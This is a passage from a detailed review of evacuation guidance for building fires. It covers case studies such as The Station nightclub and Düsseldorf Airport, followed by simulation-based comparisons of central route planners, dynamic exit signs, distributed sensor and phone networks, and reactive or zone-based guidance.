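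The club had exit signs over its doors, but people may not notice such signs even when they are working. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Improved Active Dynamic Signage System*, Galea, Xie and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which only 38% of participants detected a standard emergency exit sign. They add that during the 2001 World Trade Center attack, many people lost time because they could not find the emergency stairs, even though the stairs were marked with signs.

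### Habit or too few doors?

At The Station nightclub, people crowded the entrance partly out of habit, and directions might have sent some of them to other exits. But the doors were also too few and too narrow for everyone to get out in time, even with directions.

Simulations by Grosshandler and colleagues help to separate the two. They put 420 people into a building like the club, about the number that the model codes of 2003 would have allowed, and sent each to the nearest exit. Everyone set off at once and there was no fire. Two computer programs gave slightly different results:

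| Simulated case | Last person out (seconds) | Still inside after 90 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All doors open | 188–202 | 166–208 |
| Stage door closes after 30 seconds | 308–341 | 256–274 |
| Stage door closes after 30 seconds, interior door at the front twice as wide | 194–198 | 173–201 |

In all three cases only 20 to 22 people used the side door by the bar. When the stage door closed, about 360 of the 420 queued at the front, although the side door was free for most of the evacuation. The nearest-exit rule caused this, since the simulated people had no habits. Grosshandler and colleagues note that some people in the queue might have gone to the side door instead, although smoke could have hidden its sign from anyone who did not know the club.

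Judging by the counts, each door passed between 1 and 1.3 people a second. If all three public doors had kept up that rate for 90 seconds, 270 to 350 people would have got out, and 70 to 150 would still have been inside even with perfect directions. With the stage door lost after 30 seconds, the best possible result is about 150 to 210 people still inside, compared with 256 to 274 under the nearest-exit rule, so ideal guidance could have brought perhaps 60 to 110 more people out before conditions became lethal.

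This estimate overstates what guidance could have done, because it ignores the walk to the doors and assumes that everybody obeys at once. The real crowd also started moving only after 30 seconds, and in the remaining minute no more than about 150 people could have passed through the front and side doors combined. Good directions might have saved many lives at The Station, but they could not have got everyone out in time.

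The investigators mostly recommend changes to the building. NIST's *Key Findings and Recommendations for Improvement* advises making a nightclub's main entrance large enough for two thirds of the people allowed inside, and calculating the number of exits on the assumption that one of them is unusable. The larger entrance allows for people leaving the way they came in. The simulations support this approach, since doubling the width of the interior door made up for the loss of the stage door without anybody choosing a better exit. NIST also wants organisers to tell the audience how to get out before an event begins, which is an easy way to make the other doors more familiar.

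More time to escape would have helped too. Grosshandler and colleagues simulated the same fire with sprinklers, which put it out after about 114 seconds and kept conditions survivable for all 300 seconds of the simulation. In the simulation with all doors open, a full club emptied in less than 300 seconds.

### When the way out leads into smoke

Unlike the crowd at The Station, most people at Düsseldorf Airport on 11 April 1996 could not see the fire. Healthcare in Europe's *Fire at Dusseldorf Airport* traces it to welding work, which dropped glowing metal onto a false ceiling with a polystyrene coating above the arrivals hall. Seventeen people suffocated, eight of them in an Air France lounge that smoke had entered through the air conditioning. Their escape route also filled with smoke, because a fire door that should have protected the stairwell was missing. Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf*,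 a local report on the 25th anniversary, adds that others died in the lifts and on the arrivals level, where they could no longer get out.

Galea and colleagues count Düsseldorf among several disasters in which legally compliant exit signs failed because they could not redirect people once a route had become dangerous. A fixed sign points to the same staircase whether or not the air there is safe to breathe. People who follow the sign, or who go back the way they came, cannot tell whether the air is safe until they open the door.

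It is harder to say how much difference better signs would have made. The people in the lounge needed the missing fire door more than advice. A changeable sign could have helped them only if the system had detected the smoke, and they had seen the sign, while the stairwell was still passable. A warning might have been more helpful to people who had not yet entered a lift or gone down to the arrivals level. These accounts give the cause and place of death but not each victim's route, so we cannot tell from them how many people died because of the signs.

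### What guidance has to beat

In a single hall where people can see every door, they spread out somewhat without guidance when queues form, though they tend to do so too late and seldom switch exits once they have set off. Guidance can improve on that, but probably not by much. It can help more where walls, floors or smoke block people's view, because there they use the door they know or follow the people in front. Because so few switch exits after setting off, advice is likely to be more useful when the alarm sounds than when people have already joined a queue.

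Researchers who test guidance in simulations have to decide what the unguided crowd does. If every simulated person walks to the nearest exit and waits there however long the queue gets, almost any system that spreads people out will look good. This assumption has some support, since 99% of the participants in a trial at a Spanish railway station left by their nearest exit, but Galea and colleagues report that a loudspeaker message had told them to. A simulated crowd that knows every exit and every queue is no more realistic, and makes guidance look nearly useless. A fair comparison needs people who know only some of the exits, react to the queues they can see, and have a first choice that is hard to change.

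## Can a central planner avoid crowding by counting capacity in advance?

A central planner can work out everyone's route when the alarm sounds, before anybody moves. To do this, it has to predict the queues its own advice will create, so it needs to know where people are, how long each part of the building takes to cross, and how many people each door and stair can handle. All the evidence on such planners in this section comes from computer simulations in which everyone who receives advice follows it.

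### A copy of the building for every second

The quickest-flow problem is to find the routes and timings that get a given number of people from one place to an exit in the shortest time. The better-known maximum-flow problem is to find the most people per second that can move through a building once everyone is moving steadily. Desmet points out that a maximum-flow solution may use a route so long that even one person walking it would reach the exit after everybody else had left.

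An ordinary graph of a building includes capacities but does not represent time. Planners add time by copying the whole graph once for each time step, which gives a time-expanded network. If a corridor takes ten seconds to walk, a link runs from its near end in the copy for second 5 to its far end in the copy for second 15. Other links join each place to itself one second later, so that people can wait. Someone who passes a door at second 40 uses the door's capacity only for that second. Planning people's movement over time then becomes an ordinary flow problem on a very large network, and standard methods can find the best plan exactly.

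In the two-stair example, stair A is 30 seconds away, stair B is 60 seconds away, and each passes one person a second. Up to second 143, the network has 114 places on A and 84 on B, enough for 198 people. Second 144 adds one more on each stair, so 144 seconds is the shortest time in which all 200 people can get out. The planner can also account for a fire forecast by deleting links from the later copies. If smoke is forecast to close B after second 100, B has only 41 places. The other 159 people must use A, and the last of them gets out after 188 seconds.

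The network becomes large because it needs a copy of the building for every time step. A building with 250 places and a 15-minute plan in one-second steps needs 901 copies, or about 225,000 places. Desmet and Gelenbe cite an estimate that the work can grow with the sixth power of this number, so doubling the length of the plan could multiply the work by 64. Longer time steps make the network smaller but the plan less precise. The planner must also guess how long the evacuation will take before building the network. If the guess is too short, there is no solution and the calculation has to start again. If it is too long, much of the network is wasted.

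Hoppe and Tardos found a method that avoids the worst of this growth in theory, but Lu, George and Shekhar (2005), in *Capacity Constrained Routing Algorithms for Evacuation Planning*, write that it performs poorly in practice. They consider exact planning useful for single buildings but too slow for cities. Desmet (2014) thought it suited small buildings or the design stage, when an architect can wait minutes or hours for an answer. Computers have become much faster since then, so the size of the calculation is probably less of an obstacle for a single building.

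The other difficulty, which faster computers do not remove, is that the best plan is a timetable. It sets the second at which each person passes each door, and may require some people to wait at a junction until there is room ahead.

### Booking places one group at a time

Lu and colleagues gave up the guarantee of the best plan in exchange for speed. Their Capacity Constrained Route Planner keeps a single copy of the graph and attaches to every place and link a list of the capacity still free at each time step. It then uses capacity reservation, which means booking a place for each evacuee at each point of a route for the moment they are expected there:

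1. Using a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, find the route by which anyone still without a booking can reach an exit earliest, including any wait for a free place.
2. Work out how many people can take it together. The limit is either the number left at the starting point or the smallest free capacity along the way, at the times when they would pass.
3. Subtract that group from the free capacity at those times.
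4. Repeat until everyone has a route.

The planner adds an artificial starting point and connects it to every occupied place with links of zero length and unlimited capacity. A single search can then cover all these places, whereas an earlier version had to search from each one separately.

Lu and colleagues demonstrate the method with 30 people, three starting places and two exits. Fifteen of the people start near the exits. The first search finds a route that gets them out in four time steps, but its first link takes only six people at a time, so the planner books six. Another six follow one step later, and the remaining three go to the other exit. The 15 people who start farther away need up to 16 steps, and three of them wait two steps at a junction because the planner has already booked the space ahead for earlier groups. In this case the method finds the best possible plan.

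For the two stairs, the method produces the 115/85 split without anyone telling it to balance them. It books one person at a time and compares the earliest free places, here choosing A when they are equal:

| Person booked | Earliest place on A (seconds) | Earliest place on B (seconds) | Booking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 30 | 60 | A |
| 30th | 59 | 60 | A |
| 31st | 60 | 60 | A |
| 32nd | 61 | 60 | B |
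| 33rd | 61 | 61 | A |
| 199th | 144 | 144 | A |
| 200th | 145 | 144 | B |

The first 30 bookings go to A. By then B is equally quick, so later bookings alternate between the two. A shortest-path planner would have sent all 200 people to A, the answer in the first row.

The method can produce a slow plan because it never changes a booking once it is made. Suppose 30 people in one room can reach a stair in 10 seconds or a side door in 20, while 30 people in another room can reach only the stair, in 15 seconds. Each exit passes one person a second. The quickest plan reserves the stair for the second room from second 15 onwards and sends most of the first room to the side door, which gets everyone out in 44 seconds. But a place on the stair at second 15 gets a person from either room out equally early, so the method may give it to someone who could have used the side door. If it settles every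 tie in favour of the first room, those 30 people use both exits until second 29, and the last person from the second room gets out after 59 seconds.

These losses seem small in most cases. According to Desmet, plans in the developers' own tests came within 10% of the shortest possible time and took a third of the computing time or less to produce.

### A test in a simulated university building

Desmet and Gelenbe tested capacity reservation on their model of the Imperial College building, which has about 250 places and 400 links. Each of its three floors covers about 1,000 square metres, and both exits are on the ground floor. They kept the reservation system but replaced Dijkstra's algorithm with the Cognitive Packet Network, a decentralised way of searching for routes. The planner ran once, at the start, and needed to know only where people were then. Desmet and Gelenbe suggest estimating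 this from cameras, wireless network connections or a list of the computers in use.

They put 25, 50, 75 or 100 people on the first floor and ran each case 20 times with different starting points. According to Desmet's thesis, clearing these groups with both staircases in full use would take at least 260, 480, 700 and 920 seconds, respectively. The reserved routes came close to these minimum times in all four cases. Compared with shortest-path routes, they cut clearance time by 27% for the smallest group and 33% for the largest, which implies that shortest-path evacuations took roughly 360 and 1,400 seconds. In a typical shortest-path run with 100 people, 80 took the central staircase and 20 took the eastern one, which was idle nearly three quarters of the time.

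Desmet chose the starting positions to produce this imbalance. When the building is full, shortest paths already work well because most people on the first floor are closer to the central staircase and most people on the second floor are closer to the eastern one. He concedes that his system is somewhat unnecessary in that case. The result therefore applies when occupancy is uneven, such as on an afternoon when lectures fill one floor and the others are empty.

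The times are also very long for so few people. Each extra 25 people add 220 seconds to the lower bound, so each staircase must have passed only one person every 17.6 seconds. The 1.2-metre-wide office stair described earlier passes about 16 times as many people in the same time. With stairs as slow as the simulated ones, even 25 people spend most of the evacuation queuing, which is when balancing queues helps most.

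The bounds also imply a walk of about 40 seconds. With that walking time and a flow of 0.91 people per second on each staircase, 100 people split 80/20 would clear in about 128 seconds, and an even split would clear in 95. For 25 people, the even split would save only about eight seconds. The simulation is good evidence that booking produces the right balance between two staircases, but it probably exaggerates the time saved in a real building with so few people.

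### From personal routes to timed arrows

The planner gives each person their own route, which a phone could display. Desmet and Gelenbe preferred dynamic exit signs because many people would not have the right app, and looking at a screen while walking through a dense crowd is dangerous. A sign cannot show each person a different arrow, so they had to turn the personal routes into a schedule.

The system turns a plan of individual routes into sign directions in three steps. First, it ignores who takes which route, because crowding does not change if two people who walk at the same speed meet at a junction and swap routes. The sign only has to send the right number of people each way in each time step. Second, the system groups the directions. If the plan sends six people left and six right in one time step, the sign can point left for the first six and right for the others, changing direction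 only once. Third, the system replaces counting with a clock. Assuming that people arrive at a steady rate, the sign points left for half of the time step and right for the other half, so it needs no sensor to detect people passing.

Desmet and Gelenbe ran each combination of crowd size and time step 25 times. With 100 people, evacuations became slower and less predictable as the time step increased, because a long step hides changes in the rate at which people arrive. Small crowds did worse because everyone could pass a sign before its arrow changed. Twenty-five people take only about 70 seconds to leave the first floor, so if the time step is 144 seconds and the sign points to the central staircase for the first 72, everybody goes there. Some of these runs took longer than shortest-path evacuations, in which at least a few people used the other staircase. Others went well by luck, because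 the order of each sign's arrows was random.

In a separate set of runs for his thesis, Desmet found that the signs no longer split the crowd adequately once the time step reached 144 seconds with 25 people, or 216 seconds with 50. The shortest step he tried was 18 seconds. He also notes that grouping the arrows makes each sign send people onwards in bunches, so they do not reach the next sign at the steady rate its schedule assumes. Changing the order of the arrows from one step to the next keeps these errors from always favouring the same route.

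Short time steps therefore work best in the simulation, where everyone follows the arrow showing as they pass and nobody stays with a friend who went the other way. Real people who see an arrow change direction every few seconds may think the sign is broken. Desmet and Gelenbe knew of no research on this and recommended the longest time step that still splits the crowd acceptably.

### Weighing the fire and the crowd together

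The routes in these tests did not account for smoke or heat. Some later planners account for both the fire and the crowd, but the two described here use current readings and do not reserve capacity in advance.

Neto, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Evacuees to Improve Fire Building Evacuation Efficiency*, designed a recommender that changes the lengths of the links in a building's graph as conditions change. Light smoke adds 20% to a link, thicker smoke doubles it, and smoke that slows people from 1.2 to 0.3 metres per second multiplies it by four. Above that level, the recommender removes the link. For crowding, it estimates a delay:

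delay = P / (V × D × L)

The delay at a doorway is P / (V × D × L), where P is the number of people waiting, V their walking speed, D their density and L the usable width. For forty people at a doorway with one metre of usable width, the delay is about 30 seconds at the density where flow is highest, and about 47 seconds at three people per square metre.

Neto and colleagues simulated a congress centre of about 2,000 square metres in which one exit was blocked. They compared people who knew the building and ignored the signs with strangers who followed either fixed signs or the recommender's changing ones:

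| People | Know the building (seconds) | Fixed signs (seconds) | Recommender (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 71 | 61 | 58 |
| 30 | 89 | 95 | 60 |
| 200 | 98 | 100 | 81 |

The recommender was fastest each time, but much of the gain probably came from steering people away from the blocked exit. Without the recommender, people walked to that exit and had to turn back, even if they knew the building well. The largest saving came with 30 people, but it should have come with 200 if spreading the crowd had been the main benefit. The simulation also relied on hypothetical sensors that counted everyone and measured the hazard without error.

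The sign controller that Yen and Lin (2024), in *Intelligent Evacuation Sign Control Mechanism in IoT-Enabled Multi-Floor Multi-Exit Buildings*, developed does not count people at all. Every 27 seconds, it reads temperature and smoke sensors and runs Dijkstra's algorithm from each sign to each exit. The cost of a link is

1 + temperature / 100 + FED / 0.5 + (signs using the link) / (limit for the link)

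with temperature in degrees Celsius. The 1 stands for distance, since every link counts as one step. If the temperature reaches 100 degrees or the FED reaches 0.5, the controller treats the link as closed. The last term is meant to prevent crowding. But a sign in an empty corridor adds as much to it as a sign outside a full restaurant, and the penalty takes effect only at the next update.

Yen and Lin tested the controller on a model of the shopping mall at Taipei 101, with 294 sensors and four exits on the first floor. They used NIST's fire simulator to work out how heat and smoke would spread from burning methane or PVC, and compared the controller with fixed signs pointing to the nearest exit. With 2,000 people spread evenly through the mall and a methane fire without sprinklers, 91% escaped with the controller and 61% with fixed signs. The largest gap was 34 percentage points, with 1,500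 people who all started in the quarter of the mall where the fire broke out. In methane fires, the average gain was 12 points when people started throughout the mall and 19 when they started in that quarter. In PVC fires, whose smoke is more toxic, it was about 6 points for both starting arrangements.

Crowding seems to explain much of the difference in the methane fires. With 1,000 people spread evenly, everyone escaped even with fixed signs, so the routes must have stayed usable long enough for a smaller crowd. But the simulation penalises crowding heavily. Up to 25 people can clear a link in one 27-second step, but when 105 are there, only about ten get through in the first step. Under CFPA Europe's speed rule, flow falls much less, by about a third at three people per square metre. A harsh penalty favours any method that spreads people out, so the gain might be smaller with a more realistic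 rule.

### When the forecast is wrong

Planning ahead has a practical advantage in a fire, which is that the planner no longer depends on sensors and cables that may burn. In return, it depends on its forecast. In the two-stair example, we can calculate what different errors cost if everyone follows the original plan or, in the second case, splits in the same proportions:

| What differs from the forecast | Last person out under the plan (seconds) | Best possible (seconds) |
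| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 144 | 144 |
| Only 100 people are there, and they split 58/42 | 101 | 94 |
| Another 100 people, whom nobody counted, all join the queue at A | 244 | 194 |
| Stair B passes one person every two seconds | 228 | 172 |

A wrong headcount does little harm if the uncounted people are spread evenly. Errors about where people are matter much more, for instance if the planner misses a meeting that has just ended beside stair A. Neto and colleagues' recommender can correct such an error because it keeps counting, but it includes people only once they are in the queue, and a broken counter could make a full corridor look empty. Yen and Lin's controller doesn't use a headcount, but it fails to spread the load if a few of its signs serve most of the crowd.

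Errors in estimated speed can do as much harm. If stair B turns out to be half as fast as expected, perhaps because many people there are elderly, the plan takes 228 seconds, only one second less than sending everyone to A. Individuals falling behind is less serious. In Desmet's simulations there was nearly always a queue at each staircase, so the person at the front could take a place reserved for someone else. He expects the most harm when the average speed is wrong, because the signs then change direction too early or too late for the people they are meant to guide.

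The plan also depends on people setting off at the time it assumes. Desmet's simulated evacuees left after a random delay that was typically only a few seconds, much less than people usually take after a real alarm. Neto and colleagues' recommender would detect a slow group from the rising density, but only after the queue had formed. Yen and Lin's controller assigns a link the same weight however slowly people walk along it.

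If the fire closes a route in the plan, everyone booked on it needs a new route, and rebooking them disturbs other people's bookings. Desmet found no simple way to repair part of a plan, so the planner has to recompute the whole plan within seconds, because people will not stand and wait. Suppose smoke closes stair B without warning after 100 seconds, when 44 people are still on their way to it or queuing there. If they can reach stair A before its queue clears at 144 seconds, the last of them leaves after 188 seconds. That is as quick as if the plan had allowed for the smoke from the start, but these 44 people have had to turn back from a stair filling with smoke.

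Planners that rely on current readings can't close a link until a sensor detects smoke. A planner that forecasts the fire, like NIST's, can act earlier, but it can also close a link unnecessarily. If it stops using B after 100 seconds and the smoke never arrives, the evacuation takes 188 seconds instead of 144.

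## Can local, reactive or approximate guidance spread people out?

Booking routes in advance requires a planner with a view of the whole building and a good forecast. Designers have also tried to manage with less by having devices around the building each work out part of the routing, changing the advice as queues form, or giving everyone in an area the same instruction. Apart from some research on road traffic, the evidence in this section comes from computer simulations and one worked example, and nearly all of it assumes that people follow the advice.

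### Many computers, one staircase

*A distributed decision support system for Building Evacuation* (Filippoupolitis and Gelenbe, 2009) proposes a network of sensor nodes, which detect the hazard, and decision nodes, which are small computers at fixed points in the building. Each decision node works out the best route from its own position and passes it on to people nearby. In the paper's simulations, people got out faster and with less injury when the system was running.

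This distributes the computation over the building but doesn't necessarily spread people out. Lujak, Billhardt and colleagues note in *A Distributed Architecture for Real-Time Evacuation Guidance in Large Smart Buildings* that the system evaluates a route by its length and the hazard along it, without accounting for crowding. Decision nodes with the same map and the same fire readings will therefore send people to the same staircase, just as a central computer would.

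Bi (2013), in *Emergency and Normal Navigation in Confined Spaces*, simulated evacuations of the same Imperial College building as Desmet. In one set of runs, people had only a map on a portable device, took the shortest route and looked for another when they met the fire. In another, they followed decision nodes that ran Dijkstra's algorithm on fire readings from the whole building. With 120 people, those who followed the nodes each ran into congestion about 7.9 times on average, compared with 6.9 times for those with only a map. Bi attributes the difference to the algorithm's tendency to send everyone along a single best route.

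Local advice spreads people out only if something makes it differ. The nodes can take queues into account, or the system can vary its advice on purpose. Nodes may also happen to work from different information, for instance because updates about the fire reach some of them late.

Speed is no longer as strong an argument for local computing as it was. *GPEvac* (2026) describes a planner for shootings, not fires, that uses machine learning to update the routes for a whole building in about 15 milliseconds. A better argument is that some local devices may keep working if a fire destroys a central computer or its cables.

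### Scouting for routes

The Cognitive Packet Network began as a method for routing data through computer networks. It finds routes by sending out small messages to try them:

1. A node sends out a scout message, called a smart packet. At each place on its way, the scout usually moves on to the neighbouring place with the best record so far, and sometimes to one chosen at random.
2. If the scout reaches an exit, an acknowledgement returns along the same route, with any loops cut out. It carries the measurements that the scout collected, such as distances, fire readings or queues.
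3. Each node that the acknowledgement passes updates its list of routes and adjusts a small neural network, which has one neuron for each neighbouring place.
4. People follow the route at the top of the list.

The adjustment in step 3 depends on a reward, calculated as 1 divided by the route's travel time in seconds. Suppose a node's running average of past rewards is 0.0125, which corresponds to an 80-second route. A scout then finds a 50-second route through the place on the left, giving a reward of 0.02. This is 0.0075 above the average, so the node strengthens the neuron for the left by that amount and slightly weakens the others. If the average gives equal weight to old and new results, it rises to 0.01625, or about 62 seconds. If a queue then lengthens the left-hand route to 80 seconds, the next reward is below average, and the node starts to favour other directions.

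This search doesn't guarantee the best route. In Bi's tests, five scouts per node were enough to find some way out. Within ten scouts, half of the nodes had found the shortest route, and the routes from the rest were less than 20% longer than the shortest. The random steps matter most when conditions change. Desmet lengthened a staircase in the model after the network had settled on it, and counted the scouts needed to find the new best route. After 2,000 scouts, fewer than three quarters of the routes had changed when scouts nearly always followed the existing advice, compared with over 95% when they moved at random more often.

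Since the nodes update at different times, their advice differs a little even when they look only for short, safe routes. In Bi's simulation, this reduced the number of times each person met congestion from 7.9 to 7.5. Information about queues did more. Bi and Gelenbe (2013), in *Routing Diverse Evacuees with Cognitive Packets*, compared three methods in the same building, with a fire near the eastern staircase and 120 people inside:

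| Method | Share using the main exit | Longest queue at the central staircase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 96% | 25 |
| Scouts measuring distance | 96% | 20 |
| Scouts estimating time, including queues | 79% | 16 |

Even so, the average evacuation time hardly improved with 90 or 120 people, because new queues formed near the exits.

To estimate the time, Bi and Gelenbe predict how long each queue will be when a person gets there:

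queue on arrival = queue now + (people joining per second − people leaving per second) × walking time

If 20 people are in a queue, and each second two join and one leaves, a person who takes 30 seconds to reach it will find 50 people there. The method divides this number by the rate at which people join, which gives a wait of 25 seconds. But only one person a second gets through, so the real wait would be 50 seconds. The method therefore underestimates the delay in growing queues, which are the ones people most need to avoid.

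In this version, every node needs fire readings and a count of the people arriving and waiting. If a computer fails, scouts can no longer pass through its part of the building and routes through that part drop off the lists, so the advice may leave out a usable staircase. The rest of the network keeps working, and Desmet suggests dividing the building among many computers so that each failure affects a smaller area.

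### Downhill to the exit

The sensor network with "altitudes" described earlier uses a potential field, in which people follow falling numbers to an exit. In another version, the exit attracts people and the fire repels them, like forces in physics. Each sensor needs only its own readings and its neighbours' numbers, so nobody has to calculate a complete route.

The weakness of the method is that people can end up in a hollow. Here is a corridor with an exit at each end, where each number is the distance to the nearest exit in steps:

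```
West exit --- A(1) --- B(2) --- C(3) --- D(2) --- E(1) --- East exit
```

If fire reaches A, the sensor there raises its number to 10. B still has the number 2, which is now lower than both its neighbours' numbers, so people who go west from C get stuck at B. The directions lead east only once the sensor at B has raised its number above 3. In a large building, many sensors may have to correct their numbers in turn. According to Bi, lost messages and busy radio channels slowed this process in a test with 50 sensors, and several exits can make it less efficient.

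Most such fields don't account for crowding. Bi describes one in which the number at each sensor depends on how many people are nearby, so that routes lead away from crowds. But this field doesn't account for the spread of the fire, so it could send people into danger, and its directions may switch back and forth as the crowd moves. The sensors also don't calculate how many people the emptier route can take, so the field may spread people out without getting the last person out as soon as possible.

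If one sensor fails, the others keep their numbers and most directions remain. A sensor that stops updating is more dangerous, because people are still directed toward its low number after the route beyond it has closed.

### Messages from phone to phone

Phones and wearable devices can also pass messages directly to one another, which researchers call opportunistic communication. Kokuti and Gelenbe (2014), in *Directional Navigation Improves Opportunistic Communication for Emergencies*, simulated such a system in a burning shopping centre. The devices exchange messages over a few metres to a few tens of metres and need no other network. A device that receives news of the fire passes it to others as its owner moves. Each device then searches for the shortest safe route on its own.

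Two people standing side by side may get different routes if only one of their devices has news of a blocked corridor. This can spread people out, but only by accident, and the effect fades as the news reaches everyone. News also travels only where people go, so devices may have outdated information about a corridor that everybody is avoiding.

Gorbil's thesis, *Opportunistic Communications for Emergency Support*, reports simulations in which this kind of guidance improved evacuation by up to 14% in small emergencies and 31% in large ones, compared with shortest-path evacuation. The improvement over a system with fixed nodes was at most 9%. The system coped well when up to 20% of the nodes failed, but false information reduced its performance by up to 54%. Checking both the sender and the content of each message improved performance under attack by up to 50%.

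Phone-to-phone messages can also support a central planner. In *A Cooperative Emergency Navigation Framework using Mobile Cloud Computing* (Bi and Gelenbe, 2014), phones relay messages to a point at an exit that connects to a remote server. The phones select a relay route based on delay and remaining battery power. This system can work when the usual phone network is down, but it still depends on the connection at the exit.

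### When the emptier exit fills up

Guidance that responds to queues can overreact. Suppose 60 people are waiting at exit A and nobody is at exit B, which is 20 seconds' walk away. Each exit lets through one person a second. Every 30 seconds, the system measures both queues and sends everyone to the emptier exit:

| Seconds | Waiting at A | Waiting at B | Advice to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
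| 0 | 60 | 0 | Go to B |
| 30 | 0 | 50 | Go to A |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | Go to B |
| 90 | 0 | 30 | Go to A |
| 120 | 20 | 0 | Go to B |
| 150 | 0 | 10 | Go to A |
| 180 | 0 | 0 | |

People spend 20 of every 30 seconds walking between the exits, so only ten get out in each round. Without any advice, they would all have left through A in 60 seconds. The best plan would have sent 20 people to B and got everyone out in 40. The measurements are correct each time, but the system moves too many people. The advice therefore oscillates, because each change moves the queue to the other exit and prompts another change.

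Desmet's reactive method has this problem. It estimates the time for a route by adding up the following for each link:

(people queuing + 1) / (people who fit on the link at once) × time to cross the link

For a stair that holds two people and takes 20 seconds to cross, the estimate with nine people queuing is 100 seconds. The estimate assumes the queue won't change before the person arrives, but the advice itself changes it. The method also doesn't calculate how many people to divert, so by default it diverts everyone.

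In the simulations, the system still cleared the building about as fast as capacity reservation. But people walked much farther, and Desmet shows the path of one person whom the system sent back and forth between the two staircases. The queues at the slow simulated stairs lasted long enough for the system to correct its mistakes.

Desmet lists three ways to damp the swings: change the advice only if the new route is much better, let people follow their current route for a while first, or tell only some people to change. He tested the third by giving each person an update with a probability of 15%, 5%, 3% or 1%. People walked less at each lower probability. Clearance time did not get worse until the probability fell below 5% with 50 people in the building, or below 3% with 100. Below these thresholds, too few people changed route, and the results became more like those of shortest-path evacuation.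 At its best setting, this method beat all the others Desmet tested, including reservation, on both time and distance. But the best setting depends on the number of people, and he found no way to choose it except by trial and error.

Dynamic exit signs reduce the problem if they stand just before where queues form. People already queuing can't see them, so only new arrivals change direction. Desmet simulated signs that updated every 5 to 160 seconds, with 30 runs for each setting and crowd size. The signs stopped dividing people properly between the staircases at an interval of 80 seconds with 25 people, 120 seconds with 50, and 160 seconds with 75. With 100 people, they still worked reasonably well at 160 seconds.

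The signs began by showing the shortest routes, which sent about 80% of people to the central staircase. Once 62.5% of the crowd has passed, half of the whole crowd is on that staircase, so an update after that point cannot restore an even split. In the simulations, the method likewise failed when about 60% or more had passed before the first update. Desmet also warns that neighbouring signs may contradict each other because they work independently.

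Unlike reservation, the reactive method has to track where people are throughout the evacuation, but it can respond to a blocked corridor simply by increasing the crossing time for that link. Desmet suggests combining the two by planning in advance and correcting the plan with measurements.

Bi tested a rule that makes people pass a set number of places, called the "movement depth", before they accept new advice. With 120 people and three runs per setting, about 27% died when they accepted new advice at every place, and nobody died at a depth of three or more. Three runs are too few to show that a depth of three is safe. Bi explains that people who keep changing routes follow only the first step of each and never complete a good one. In a later test with ten runs per setting, Bi and Gelenbe again found the best result at a depth of three. Survival declined gradually as the depth increased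 to ten, because people were following outdated advice. Bi and Gelenbe's system therefore drops a route as soon as fire reaches any part of it, but they warn that people may by then be too close to the fire to turn back.

Researchers have found the same overreaction in road traffic. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) attributes strong swings in simulated travel times to late information, since the newest report comes from the last vehicle to finish the route. Predictions based on the number of vehicles on the route when a driver sets off gave better results. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) describes experiments in which people repeatedly chose between two options and too many switched at once. Telling the right number to switch and the others to stay reduced the excess switching most. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing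 Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, propose limiting how quickly drivers react to congestion. In the model in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021), giving the information to only a fraction of drivers also helped. But people in a fire evacuate only once, while drivers and volunteers can make the same choice many times.

### Putting a price on crowded passages

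Local computers can also work out between them how many people should take each route. Lujak and colleagues propose a separate program for each room, or for each part of a large hall. Bluetooth beacons let people's phones determine their position, and the phones send it to the nearest program together with any special needs. The programs then plan the routes as follows:

1. Each program lists the safest routes from its area and removes those that take much longer than the quickest. In the worked example, it keeps routes that take up to 15% longer.
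2. It requests space on these routes for the number of people per minute that it has to evacuate.
3. If the requests for a passage exceed its capacity, the price of that passage goes up, and the programs choose again.
4. When the requests fit, each program divides its routes among the people in its area.

The price works like extra walking time. In the earlier example with two stairs, stair B is 30 seconds farther away than stair A. If too many people want A, its price can rise to the equivalent of 30 seconds, which makes both stairs equally attractive.

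The plan must also be fair, because Lujak and colleagues expect people to accept a route that helps everyone only if it does not harm them individually. Under their rule, no area's evacuation time may be lower than another's raised to the power α, a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.9, if people in one area need 100 seconds, no other area may take less than 63. An α of 1 would require equal times. The limit depends on the unit of time, so the same rule gives a minimum of 95 seconds when times are measured in minutes. Any such rule may also exclude the fastest plan for the crowd as a whole.

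In principle this method can come closer to the best plan than most local guidance, but Lujak and colleagues support it only with a worked example whose numbers are inconsistent. The example is a fire in a building with five halls and one staircase. Each minute, 23.4 people leave hall C through a passage that can take 30, and 26.8 people must leave hall B through the same passage or a second one. The published solution sends 14.7 of the people from hall B through the first passage, which brings its total to 38.1, above its capacity. A workable plan would send 6.6 that way and 20.2 through the second passage. The figure for hall B also seems to be wrong, since 400 people leaving over 30 minutes is only 13.3 a minute. There is no evidence yet that the method finds workable routes quickly enough in a fire, though these errors do not show that it fails.

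The programs also need the layout of the building, the positions and needs of everyone inside, and up-to-date readings of smoke and temperature. The phones report anyone who averages more than 5 kilometres an hour for ten seconds as running, and if over a fifth of the people in a space are reported as running, the system registers a panic. But 5 kilometres an hour is a brisk walk, so an orderly evacuation could be registered as a panic.

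Each program keeps its own copy of the map and safety readings, so it might still give advice if it lost contact with the others, but it would no longer receive new prices or readings. New safety readings reach the programs through a shared record, so if that record failed, all of them could be left with old readings.

### One colour for each zone

Guidance can also be less precise, giving everyone in an area the same advice. In *LED Wristbands for Cell-Based Crowd Evacuation*, Lopez-Carmona and Paricio-Garcia (2020) simulated 3,400 spectators on the ground floor of Madrid Arena, which has eight exits. They divided the floor into 42 zones. Every five seconds, a central controller assigns each zone the colour of an exit, and wristbands there light up in that colour. The controller estimates the density in each zone with heat-sensing cameras or other people counters, but it doesn't have to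 identify anyone.

For each zone, the controller scores every exit based on its distance and width, the crowd on the way and the crowd at the exit. It then picks an exit at random, with higher-scoring exits more likely, so similar zones can get different colours. To reduce switching back and forth, it adds points to the zone's current exit. This bonus is zero at the start, reaches half its full value when half of the people have left, and continues to grow. The controller can therefore change its advice freely while the crowd is large, and its advice becomes steadier as the building empties.

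The system cannot split people within a zone, even if the best plan would send half of them each way. Smaller zones would allow finer control, but would make the controller harder to tune and could cause people's colours to change more often.

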